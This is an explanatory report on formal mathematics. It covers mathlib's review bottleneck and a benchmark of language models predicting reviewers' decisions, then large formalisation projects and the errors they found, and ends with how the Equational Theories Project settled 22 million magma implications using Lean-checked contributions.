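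Two weeks compares well with a mathematics journal, but some people wait much longer. In May 2026 the queue included a newcomer's definition of directed hypergraphs, which had spent 97 days in review and received comments only from bots. Another pull request had just 25 new lines about graphs, and after 39 days it had no assigned reviewer and one comment, also from a bot. The page lists the least recently updated pull requests first, so these cases are not typical. Such waits are still discouraging, and a newcomer who gets no answer for three months may not come back.

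The number of reviewers has grown more slowly than the number of contributors. Rothgang's slides from October 2025 give 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom were maintainers. By August 2026 there were 770 contributors, an increase of 18%, and 60 reviewers, an increase of 13%. The number of maintainers had risen by only two, to 28. Most maintainers also teach or supervise students, so the headcount overstates the time available for review.

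Reviewers who aren't maintainers do part of the reviewing. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 4,986 merged pull requests, of which 1,659, or one in three, had first received a "maintainer merge", a reviewer's formal recommendation to merge. The share was still about a third in August 2026. Maintainers decided on the other two thirds without such a recommendation.

The community has tried several ways to speed up review. In January 2025 Kevin Buzzard proposed weekly online meetings where anyone could help review pull requests or find reviewers for them. Authors can mark trivial changes as "easy", and reviewers often look at those first. Changes generally don't qualify if they touch more than 25 lines, add a definition or alter an existing statement.

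The Lean community's *Mathlib review and triage dashboard* helps people find the right pull request. GitHub, the website that hosts mathlib's code, shows when each pull request last changed, but even a passing comment from a bystander resets that date. The dashboard adds up the time each pull request has spent waiting for review. It has separate pages for authors, reviewers and maintainers with little time, and a small triage team uses it to look for stalled pull requests.

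None of this creates much more reviewing time. The Mathlib Initiative, which started in September 2025 as a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, enables existing reviewers to spend more time reviewing. Commelin (2026), in *The Mathlib Initiative*, names review times among the challenges the initiative has worked on.

The other option is to train new reviewers. Dillies and Andrew Yang, with help from Rothgang, ran the first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp in Stockholm from 30 March to 2 April 2026. They wanted people who already knew Lean well, with about ten merged pull requests as a rule of thumb, and their website lists 14 participants. According to the organisers, newcomers could find plenty of help with contributing, but reviewers had to learn on their own. One lecture covered what to consider when accepting a pull request, and another was called "How to fool authors into writing lemmas they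 need". The participants then reviewed real pull requests in small groups, and the group leaders reviewed their reviews.

In *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*, Hannah and Rida (2026) describe what they found difficult about reviewing. Rida had reviewed pull requests for two years but struggled to suggest more than small style changes, and often wondered whether a suggestion was really an improvement. Hannah had never reviewed for mathlib and felt uneasy about correcting people with more experience. Following Rothgang's advice to "be a curious reviewer", she turned uncertain objections into questions about why the author had made a choice.

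Both planned to keep reviewing, and the organisers intended the mentoring to continue for several months. It is too early to know how many of the 14 participants will become regular reviewers, but all 14 would be a substantial addition to a group of 60. Rothgang has announced another bootcamp near Bonn in January 2027.

### Can language models predict the reviewers' decisions?

If reviewers are the bottleneck, a language model that could do part of their work would be valuable. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether models can do this. It collects 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which had passed the build, from 33,444 pull requests that had closed by 5 April 2026. Mathlib had accepted 11,409 of them. The other 4,486 counted as not ready because the author later revised them or the pull request was never accepted.

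A model had to label each version as ready, not ready or uncertain. Its input was the changed code, nearby code and a short digest of mathlib's guidelines. A second round added reports from linters and other automatic checks, and a third also added the author's title and description. The researchers hid all reviewers' comments, which would have revealed the answer.

They tested four open-weight models on the whole set. They also tested two coding agents, which could search a copy of mathlib, on samples of 500 accepted and 500 unready versions. The results for the third round were:

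| System | Accepted versions it called ready | Unready versions it called not ready | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 2.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 38.0% | 12.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% |
| Kimina-Prover | 0.0% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Tossing a coin or approving everything would give an average of 50%. Codex approved almost everything and scored only slightly higher. The systems below 50% often answered "uncertain" or did not answer in the required format, and the researchers counted both as errors. Kimina and Goedel, trained to write Lean proofs, mostly replied with Lean code or an essay.

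Another test avoids some of these problems. The researchers took pairs of versions from the same pull request, an early one and the one mathlib accepted, and checked which a model scored higher. DeepSeek scored the accepted version higher in 51% of pairs, so its scores hardly reflected the improvements made in review.

These results are weak evidence of what the best models could do. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off, and that model is older than GPT-6 Astra, which lowered the bound on prime gaps to 186. Claude Code had five minutes for each version, and more than a third of its attempts ran out of time. When it gave a valid answer, its scores were somewhat informative, ranking an accepted version above an unready one about 66% of the time.

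The task may also be harder than reviewing. Only 799 of the unready versions came from pull requests that were never merged. Most of the others were early versions that the author later revised, perhaps just to rename a lemma, and a good reviewer might have approved some of them. Xie and colleagues did not test human experts on the same task, so nobody knows what score would be good.

Reviewers need useful comments more than a verdict. The researchers took twelve cases in which a system had correctly judged a version not ready and compared its reasons with the human reviewers' comments. Codex found the same problem as the reviewers in two of its three cases and part of it in the third, and Claude Code found part of it in all three. The six explanations from DeepSeek and Goedel were either unrelated to the reviewers' concerns or unsupported by them. Twelve cases are too few to measure anything,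 but they suggest that an agent could already point reviewers to some real problems. However, a system that approves 92% of good code and also most bad code shouldn't decide what goes into the library.

### Review in other libraries

Mathlib has required review from the beginning. The Mizar Mathematical Library, the oldest of the large libraries of formal mathematics, made review mandatory in 2006 and also introduced tools to find duplicate lemmas. Mizar's reviewers, like mathlib's, were dealing with problems that machine checking does not catch.

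The Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, consists of separate articles, about half of which analyse particular algorithms. It had 4.8 million lines of code in 2025, compared with 3.7 million for Mizar and 1.9 million for mathlib. New articles have to pass its linters, but older ones don't. Rothgang compares the archive with LeanPool, a collection of Lean projects outside mathlib that may contain duplicate or conflicting definitions. Collections like these can accept a project without making it agree with all the others, but anyone combining two projects may have to reconcile their definitions.

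Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed "merely true", a Lean library for AI-generated mathematics that would have no human review. thequantummilkman quotes the rules in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. The library would automatically accept any contribution that came from an approved account and passed its checks, even if it was badly organised or repeated an existing result. Whenever mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would delete every file that no longer compiled, in the hope that someone would repair it. In mathlib, a contributor whose change breaks other people's proofs has to repair them before bors will merge the change.

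## What have shared formalisation projects cost, and which errors did they find?

Most of the mathematics added to mathlib is already well established, but some groups have instead formalised a single long proof, often a recent one that few people had read closely. Before AI systems could do much of the writing, these projects took between three weeks and eleven years. They found many errors in proofs that mathematicians had already read, but nearly all were small, and the main theorems still held.

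### Dividing up a proof

The organisers first write a blueprint, which breaks the proof into definitions and lemmas small enough for one person to handle. Software that Patrick Massot developed in 2020 displays the blueprint as a graph, with arrows showing which statements depend on others and colours showing which are ready to formalise or finished. Somebody enters each statement in Lean with the placeholder `sorry` for its proof, and anyone may then replace the placeholder with a proof.

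Take the theorem that the product of three consecutive numbers, such as 4 × 5 × 6 = 120, is always divisible by 6. Its blueprint could have one node for divisibility by 2, another for divisibility by 3, and a third, which depends on both, for the theorem itself:

```
theorem two_dvd (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

theorem three_dvd (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  sorry

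theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 := two_dvd n
  have h3 := three_dvd n
  omega
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". The proof of `six_dvd` is finished apart from the two gaps above it. It cites both lemmas, then uses the arithmetic tactic `omega` to conclude that a number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. Two strangers could each fill one gap. One might use the fact that every second number is even, while the other works through the possible remainders on division by 3. Neither has to read the other's proof or know what the lemmas are for.

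The contributors only have to agree on the formal statements. If the organisers had written `2 ∣ n * (n + 1)` in the first lemma, which is true but concerns a different product, `omega` would fail and they would see that the plan needed another step. A false lemma can do more damage, because Lean would accept `5 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)` with a `sorry`, and others could build on it for weeks before someone tried to prove it and failed.

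Software engineers call this separation an abstraction boundary. People on one side use an object through a short list of its properties, and people on the other side can choose how to construct it. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, argue that mathematicians have always worked this way, but printed papers do not enforce the boundaries. An author may write that a result follows "by the proof of" someone else's lemma, because the proof shows more than the lemma states. Lean doesn't allow this, so anyone who needs something from inside a proof has to turn it into a separate definition or lemma.

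A `sorry` can also stand in for a definition. Commelin and Topaz led a project whose main theorem states that certain groups, called Ext groups, are zero. The team could list the properties Ext should have and use them before anyone had constructed it. Later they had to extend a working definition of Ext to more complicated objects. Lean flagged the proofs that relied on details of the old definition, and proofs that used only the listed properties needed no changes.

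Tao (2023) described the result as "decoupling". Mathematicians who understand the whole argument can work on the blueprint without knowing much Lean, and Lean experts can prove lemmas without knowing the field. But somebody has to write the blueprint, which needs more detail than a journal article normally contains. Tao (2025) concluded from several projects that a good blueprint includes pedantic details that authors would often treat as obvious.

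### Flyspeck and the Kepler referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined a long text with large computer calculations, and the journal assigned it twelve referees. After years of review, the referees "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

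The referees found no fatal problem. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that every assertion they checked in detail was essentially correct. But the proof had too many steps for them to check them all reliably, so it appeared in full in 2006 without their complete certification.

Hales had announced a way around them in January 2003. The Flyspeck project, named after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler", would formalise both the text and the calculations. Lean did not exist yet, so the participants used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. They worked mainly in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi, and the final paper has 22 authors.

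A book by Hales served as the blueprint. The lemma numbers changed as he revised it, so each lemma also had a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY, that linked it to its formal version. One drawback of the project's loose organisation was that it ended up with three list libraries, because contributors had brought their own.

Flyspeck took about 20 work-years and produced around half a million lines of code. Much of the effort went into reworking the mathematics. As Hales rewrote the original proof in enough detail to formalise, it grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up the space around the balls, which made the text much shorter. Every week Hales considered whether revising the proof or formalising it as it stood would help the project more, and until shortly before the end he chose to revise it.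 The 20 work-years therefore probably overstate the work needed to formalise a proof that was already in good order.

The team finished in 2014. A laptop can check the main part of the proof in about five hours, but the proof also depends on about a thousand inequalities, which took some 5,000 processor hours to check. HOL Light checked most of the proof, and Isabelle checked that a list of possible counterexamples was complete. The statement of the Isabelle result was translated by hand into HOL Light, where the rest of the proof assumes it. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project, and neither system could check that the two versions meant the same thing.

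### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a number theorist and Fields Medallist, asked the formalisation community to check one of his theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were developing a replacement for topological spaces, one of the basic notions of mathematics, and the theorem would let people use the replacement in real analysis.

Scholze explained in *Liquid tensor experiment* why he wanted the proof checked. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with it and thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details. Study groups around the world had worked through the new theory, but as far as he knew they had all stopped before this argument. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without reading the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed, and he didn't think being 99.9% sure was enough for something so basic. He also worried because some top mathematicians had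 once accepted his proof of another well-known conjecture, which then turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

The team finished on 14 July 2022, about 19 months after the challenge. The draft announcement by Commelin (2022), in *blogpost*, lists 18 people who worked on the formalisation and six others who gave technical help. Scholze answered mathematical questions throughout. The code came to 90,967 lines, or 72,661 without blank lines and comments.

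Scholze's theorem was correct, but the project found one oversight of the kind he had feared. The proof had tacitly assumed that a certain lower limit is reached. This can fail. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on get as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it. Very minor changes to the argument fixed the problem. Scholze thought a reader would probably have missed it. He had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in his head at once, and he expected readers to have the same difficulty.

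The team also had to keep up with changes to mathlib. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reports that they once went six months without updating, and that catching up was so difficult they had to do it in several steps. More than 32,000 lines of the project were general results that belonged in mathlib. The participants at first tried to submit these as they went along, but could not do this while also working on the theorem. Baanen and colleagues warn that if a project falls too far behind mathlib, its contributors may never be able to add their results to the library.

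### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

The third project was much faster. In November 2023 Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It concerns sets of strings of zeros and ones, added position by position with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. If adding the members of a set A to each other produces at most K times as many strings as A contains, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a set that is no larger than A and closed under addition.

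Tao's *Blueprint is starting!* (2023) reported that Yaël Dillies had a skeleton blueprint online by 15 November. On 5 December, Lean accepted the theorem without any `sorry`. The paper was 33 pages long and had not yet been submitted to a journal, according to Kevin Buzzard, quoted in MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. About thirty people took part. Plus' *Proof assistants part 2* describes some as computer scientists and others as people who just enjoyed puzzles.

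Tao estimated that he wrote only about 5% of the code. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) says he spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating the other contributors. People could claim tasks from a thread of outstanding work, which prevented duplicated effort in all but one case.

The new ideas were fairly easy to formalise. The technical steps that a mathematician would call obvious, such as basic properties of independent random variables, took longest. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines. By his account, they all dealt with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty whose properties the paper reviews in an appendix, and none concerned the main part of the paper.

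| Project | People | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyspeck | 22 authors | 2003–2014, about 20 work-years | About 500,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 18, plus 6 who gave technical help | December 2020 to July 2022 | About 91,000 |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | About 30 | Three weeks in 2023 | More than 5,000 from one contributor alone |

The Freiman–Ruzsa proof was short and needed no large calculations, so these figures don't show that formalisation in general came to take hundreds of times less work within a decade. Buzzard pointed out that a paper of this kind stays relatively close to the axioms, whereas a new paper in algebraic number theory may depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. The Freiman–Ruzsa team also had help from many of the people who had written mathlib, which already contained plenty of probability theory.

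Massot replied to Tao that he thought fame had mattered too. He wrote that if Scholze or Tao proposes a project, 15 people start work on it immediately, and that "it simply doesn't work otherwise". He mentioned two less famous projects that also succeeded, but much more slowly. He noted that at least 2,000 mathematics preprints had appeared in the three weeks this team took to formalise one.

Volunteers also had little to gain professionally. Commelin noted in the same discussion that it was still unclear how mathematicians would credit formalisers or value their work on the job market. Junior mathematicians had faced much the same difficulty in Polymath. Tao offered to mention contributions in letters of reference.

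### Errors that readers had missed

The Freiman–Ruzsa project found only very minor typos in the paper, which its four authors had gone over several times. There were more slips in the blueprint, which sometimes left out standard technical assumptions.

In October 2023, Tao found an error in his own new preprint, about an inequality for polynomials, while formalising it to learn Lean. One formula contained the fraction (n − 1)/(n − k − 1), and the argument allowed the case n = 3 and k = 2, which makes the denominator zero. He noticed the problem when he had to prove that n − 3 was positive but knew only that n was greater than 2. The argument still worked for larger n, and he repaired it by handling the small cases with a cruder method and adjusting some constants.

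This was a real gap but easy to fix, and few experts can have read the preprint by then. The formalisation took more work. Tao (2023) finished formalising the repaired section on 27 October and reported that each line of proof had taken about an hour. At that rate, a forty-line page would take a full working week.

Sébastien Gouëzel found a more serious gap in the published proof of a theorem by Vladimir Shchur while formalising it in Isabelle. The theorem is about hyperbolic spaces, in which lines spread apart much faster than they do on a flat plane. In such a space, a path that is roughly as short as possible stays close to the shortest path, and the theorem bounds how far it can stray. Shchur's proof did not establish this bound, and he and Gouëzel needed new mathematics to prove it. They published the correct argument in 2019, along with the computer-checked proof.

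The most alarming error was in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby on divided powers, which substitute for expressions such as x²/2 and x³/6 in number systems where one can't divide by 2 or 6. Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which he has led since 2024, needed this theory. Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising it from Roby's paper when Chambert-Loir found that part of the argument did not work.

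Mathematicians had relied on Roby's paper for decades. Divided powers underlie crystalline cohomology, which is important in number theory, and the New Scientist report summarised in Wheeler (2024), "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof", described the error as underlying a widely used branch of modern mathematics. But nobody seriously expected that branch to prove unsound, because people had used it so heavily since the 1970s that a false foundational result would probably have caused a visible contradiction somewhere. The repair was quick because the number theorist Brian Conrad knew of a different proof in a textbook.

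Fixing the mathematics was easier than formalising it. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir, 2025) describes the formalisation of Roby's construction as still in progress a year later and lists several difficulties, including "invisible mathematics".

Flyspeck provides the best evidence about refereeing, since few proofs have had so many referees. The project corrected hundreds of small errors. Hales and colleagues report that the most significant one was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), an article on the project's progress, dealt with it five years before the formal proof was complete. The formalisers then worked from the new version of the proof, so they do not claim to have shown that the original was otherwise free of errors.

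### Were the errors worth the cost?

These projects were not worth the effort if the only aim was to find false theorems. Flyspeck took 20 work-years to confirm a result that its referees already believed. The thirty people on the Freiman–Ruzsa project found some typos. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days* reports that Buzzard put the chance that the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct at 99.9% even without a formal version. He wrote that the first complete formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics.

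Formalisation is more useful when human review has already failed. Twelve referees could not certify the Kepler proof, and Scholze could not find anyone to read his proof. In both cases formalisation resolved doubts that further reading was unlikely to settle. It can also reduce later work. Soon after the Freiman–Ruzsa paper appeared, Jyun-Jie Liao found an argument that reduced the 12 in the theorem to 11. The existing code covered most of what the new argument needed, and the project formalised the improvement in a second stage, which Reservoir's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* lists as complete.

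Massot thought the blueprints were valuable in themselves. In his experience, a vague understanding of the mathematics slows formalisers down more than any technical trouble with Lean, and a detailed blueprint removes much of the vagueness. He hoped that students with no access to an expert would learn from the blueprints, even if they had no interest in Lean.

There seems to be no systematic estimate of how often published proofs contain errors, or of how many of those errors are fatal. The cases here can't provide one, or show that published theorems are almost always true, because formalisers have mostly chosen famous theorems that they already believed, and famous theorems get more scrutiny than ordinary ones. Scholze's earlier mistake shows that a proof can satisfy experts and still be beyond repair. Counting the corrections that journals publish would miss errors that nobody reported.

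A proper estimate would require trying to formalise a random sample of published papers and recording which proofs failed and which of those could be repaired. At an hour per line, nobody was going to do that for a few hundred ordinary papers. It has become much more realistic since September 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the AI system Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days.

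## How did the Equational Theories Project settle 22 million questions with untrusted contributors?

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project on 25 September 2024 to answer 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions in algebra. Anyone could contribute an answer, as long as it came with a proof in Lean. More than fifty people took part, and by 14 April 2025 they had settled every question, mostly with the help of programs that were also untrusted.

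The final report by Bolan and colleagues has 34 authors. Many are mathematicians or computer scientists, but one works in biomedical engineering and seven list no affiliation. The contributors didn't all share a mathematical vocabulary, so they would have struggled to check each other's work by reading it.

### Magmas and laws

A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation, which the project writes as ◇, doesn't have to follow any other rules. The integers form a magma if ◇ means addition, and a different one if it means subtraction.

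An equational law is a rule that an operation may or may not follow, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, or the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. A magma satisfies a law if the equation holds whatever elements replace the letters. Addition satisfies both laws and subtraction satisfies neither. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

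The project covered every law that uses the operation at most four times. There are 4,694 of these, numbered E1 to E4694, if laws that differ only in the choice of letters or in which side comes first are counted as the same. The project asked whether each law implies each of the other 4,693, which gives the 22 million questions.

Take E41, which is x ◇ x = y ◇ z, and E46, which is x ◇ y = z ◇ w. E46 means that the operation always gives the same result. It implies E41, because one can choose y to be the same as x and then rename the other letters. E41 looks weaker, since its left side only covers an element combined with itself. But for any elements x, y, z and w, E41 makes x ◇ x equal to x ◇ y and also equal to z ◇ w. So x ◇ y = z ◇ w, and the two laws are equivalent. In Lean, the second half of the argument looks like this:

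```
class Magma (G : Type) where
  op : G → G → G

infixl:65 " ◇ " => Magma.op

theorem E41_implies_E46 (G : Type) [Magma G]
    (h : ∀ x y z : G, x ◇ x = y ◇ z) :
    ∀ x y z w : G, x ◇ y = z ◇ w := by
  intro x y z w
  calc
    x ◇ y = x ◇ x := (h x x y).symm
    _ = z ◇ w := h x z w
```

To show that one law does not imply another, a single magma is enough. The operation NAND on the set {0, 1} gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise gives 1:

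| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The order of the inputs makes no difference, so NAND is commutative. But 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1, whereas (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, so it is not associative. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. Lean can confirm both facts by trying every combination of inputs:

```
def nand (x y : Bool) : Bool := !(x && y)

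example : ∀ x y : Bool, nand x y = nand y x := by decide

example : ¬ ∀ x y z : Bool,
    nand x (nand y z) = nand (nand x y) z := by decide
```

Every true implication in the project can be proved by a finite chain of substitutions, and every false one has a magma as a counterexample, although that magma may be infinite. However, no program can settle all questions of this type, so nobody could be sure at the start that the project would finish.

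### Fewer questions

Equivalent laws imply the same laws and are implied by the same laws, and the 4,694 laws fall into only 1,415 equivalence groups. The largest group has 1,496 laws, all equivalent to x = y, which holds only in a magma with a single element. Many laws in this group are easy to recognise. In x = y ◇ z, for example, the right side doesn't depend on x, so any two choices of x must be equal.

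Some answers also follow from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B can't imply C. Every law also has a mirror image, in which each x ◇ y becomes y ◇ x, and A implies B exactly when A's mirror image implies B's.

About 37.12% of the implications are true, or 8,178,279 counting each law's trivial implication of itself. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof. The project also needed to refute 586,925 false implications directly, but one magma can refute many at once. For instance, a magma with six elements satisfies two of the laws and breaks 23 others, so it refutes 46 implications.

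Lean checked these roughly 600,000 answers, and a program outside Lean worked out the other 21 million from them. Lean would have taken too long to compile a separate theorem for every answer. Bolan and colleagues say a single Lean theorem could cover all of them instead, but they had not proved one. The rules for combining answers are simple, so an error in this step is unlikely, but Lean's kernel did not check it.

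### Finding counterexamples

The participants began by searching all of the roughly 4.3 billion operation tables for magmas with two to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of these tables were enough to refute 13,632,566 of the 13,855,357 false implications. The search could not continue to five elements because there are about 300 quadrillion tables of that size.

Linear models made it possible to search much larger tables. In a linear model, x ◇ y = ax + by for some fixed a and b, so one only has to try different values of a and b. Take the numbers 0 to 10 and let x ◇ y be the remainder of x + 7y on division by 11. This magma satisfies E1286, which is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y):

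- x ◇ y = x + 7y
- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y, which has the same remainder as 8x + 3y
- y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) = y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y, which has the same remainder as x

But 1 ◇ 1 = 8, so the magma breaks the law x = x ◇ x. E1286 therefore does not imply that law.

Some false implications have no finite counterexample. For integers x and y, let x ◇ y be the result of moving x one step away from y, and let x ◇ x = x. This magma satisfies E1648, which is x = (x ◇ y) ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ y). For example, if x is 0 and y is 5, then x ◇ y is −1 and (x ◇ y) ◇ y is −2. Moving −1 one step away from −2 gives 0. The magma does not satisfy E206, which is x = (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ y, because the right side is 1 when x is 0 and y is 1. So E1648 does not imply E206, but every finite magma that satisfies one of these laws also satisfies the other. The proof for finite magmas uses the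 fact that a function from a finite set to itself can't reach every element if it reaches one of them twice.

The most flexible way to build an infinite counterexample was a greedy construction. One starts with a few entries of a table that already break the second law, then fills in the missing entries one at a time, always keeping to the first law. Bolan and colleagues use this method to show that E73, which is x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), does not imply x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. They start with four entries:

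- 0 ◇ 0 = 1
- 0 ◇ 1 = 2
- 0 ◇ 2 = 0
- 1 ◇ 0 = 3

These already break the second law, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) = 2 but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 = 3. If the next missing entry is 0 ◇ 3, one adds a new element, 4, and sets 0 ◇ 3 = 4. Since 3 is 1 ◇ 0, E73 requires 1 = 0 ◇ (0 ◇ (1 ◇ 0)) = 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 3) = 0 ◇ 4, so one also sets 0 ◇ 4 = 1. Repeating this forever fills an infinite table.

The hard part is proving that two requirements never force different values for the same entry, which would block the process. Two extra rules prevent this for E73. No element may appear twice in a column, and x ◇ y may never equal y. Other laws needed many more rules, and people checking by hand often missed some of the possible conflicts. Automated provers and Lean revealed important gaps in these arguments, and some of the arguments needed major revisions.

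### Provers and their output

Automated theorem provers are programs that search for proofs on their own. The project mainly used Vampire and Prover9. To prove that one law implies another, these programs assume that the first is true and the second is false, then derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. With suitable settings, Prover9 could prove every true implication in the project. Mace4, a companion program to Prover9, searched for finite counterexamples.

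Vampire can also refute an implication by deriving everything it needs to without reaching a contradiction. This shows that a counterexample exists, even if it is infinite. In *Case Study*, Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) report 304 implications that they could refute only this way. At least 196 of them have no finite counterexample.

As with Lean's tactics, nobody had to trust these provers. A prover can usually output a record of the steps in its proof, and participants wrote scripts to translate these records into Lean. For Vampire, they programmed a Lean version of each kind of step it takes, so that its record could become a list of Lean commands. MagmaEgg, a prover that a participant had written for the project, produced proofs that used only the basic properties of equality.

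Translating the records took some skill. Vlad Tsyrklevich (2024), one of the most active contributors, found converting one kind of Vampire proof trickier than expected. Duper, a prover that runs inside Lean, was much simpler. But the maintainers did not want the main repository to depend on such extensions, so participants had to rewrite those proofs without them.

The provers' input could also be wrong. Participants wanted Prover9 to use the fact that a column of a finite magma's table has no repeats exactly when it contains every element. In Prover9's notation, each half of this statement needs "all" in front of it. Without it, Prover9 applies the statement to each choice of elements separately. It can then compare an entry with itself, which makes the first half trivially true, and conclude that every column contains every element, which is false in general. Bolan and colleagues admit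 that mistakes of this kind led to false proofs of the one implication the project never settled. Lean would have rejected such a proof because it would also have required a proof of the incorrect assumption.

The participants also trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the text of the two laws. They used 60% of the answers to train it and another 20% to tune it, and it was right 99.7% of the time on the remaining 20%. That is impressive for such a simple model, but at that rate it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million answers wrong, with no indication of which ones. It could suggest which answers to try to prove first. Large language models were less useful in 2024. They helped to write the project's websites, and ChatGPT once suggested a set of rules that, after a formal check, settled every implication from one law. On the hard cases, their suggestions added nothing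 the participants hadn't already thought of.

### Tasks, claims and conjectures

In the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao had kept a list by hand of who was working on what. The Equational Theories Project automated this:

1. An organiser posted a task on GitHub, often after a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum.
2. A contributor claimed the task by commenting on it. A program made sure that only one person could hold a task at a time, and contributors could give up a task they were unable to finish.
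3. The contributor submitted a pull request.
4. Servers built the project with the new code and rechecked the proofs, both with Lean's own kernel and with a separate checker called lean4lean. Maintainers reviewed the code.
5. If everything was in order, a maintainer merged the pull request.

The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem later adopted the same system.

Nobody knew the proofs yet, so a blueprint could not list all the steps in advance, and the project instead tracked progress with a dashboard that showed how many implications were resolved, conjectured or unknown. "Conjectured" meant that someone had an informal proof that was not yet in Lean. Participants marked these implications with a special keyword in the code, so others could see that an argument existed without mistaking it for a checked result. The dashboard took its figures directly from the Lean code and updated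 after every change, so nobody could overstate the project's progress by editing a web page.

Another tool, the Finite Magma Explorer, listed which of the 4,694 laws a table satisfied. If the table refuted an unresolved implication, the tool displayed instructions for submitting it. Participants could also post a link to a table in the forum, where anyone could see at once that the table refuted an implication.

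### What the maintainers still had to check

Formal statements were unusually easy for reviewers to check. The project had already generated a Lean definition for each law, so someone who proved that E999 implies E86 could refer to `Equation999` and `Equation86` instead of writing out the laws. Once the maintainers were confident in the definition of a magma and the list of laws, they could understand almost any new result from its name. In a project like the Liquid Tensor Experiment, by contrast, reviewers had to think about whether each new definition meant what it should.

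The project also banned the tactic `native_decide`, which can carry out long calculations quickly but relies on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. It allowed only a small set of trusted axioms. The maintainers asked contributors to list the lemmas that each use of `simp` needed, so that later changes to mathlib would be less likely to break the proof.

Lean could not check the scripts that built the project, collected the results and drew the graphs. Bolan and colleagues warn that a simple indexing error in such a script could have produced many false conjectures and misdirected contributors. People had to find these bugs by testing, or wait for a user to report them.

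The worst organisational problem was that the project started with too few maintainers and had to work out their roles as it went along. Some early code therefore received too little review. For instance, contributors developed a theory of free magmas before noticing that mathlib already had one. By then so much code depended on their version that they kept it. Someone also put all the laws into a single file, which became unmanageably large. The project's paper recommends choosing a team of maintainers before inviting the public.

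Participants also lost time because they were inexperienced. Their searches failed to find a counterexample showing that E1518 does not imply E47, so they worked out an enormous one by hand. Mace4 can find one with only 15 elements if the user adds a few facts that follow from E1518. But a slower approach could also be useful. For E854, participants developed a detailed theory to refute certain implications, and others later found finite tables that made it unnecessary. If the tables had come first, participants would probably never have developed the theory.

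### The last implications

By 16 October 2024, three weeks after launch, only 362 of the 22 million questions had no answer. Those 362 and the remaining formalisation took another six months. Perhaps two dozen implications each needed their own construction. The hardest was showing that E1729, which is x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), does not imply E817, which is x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). Several people worked on this for months, and the Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

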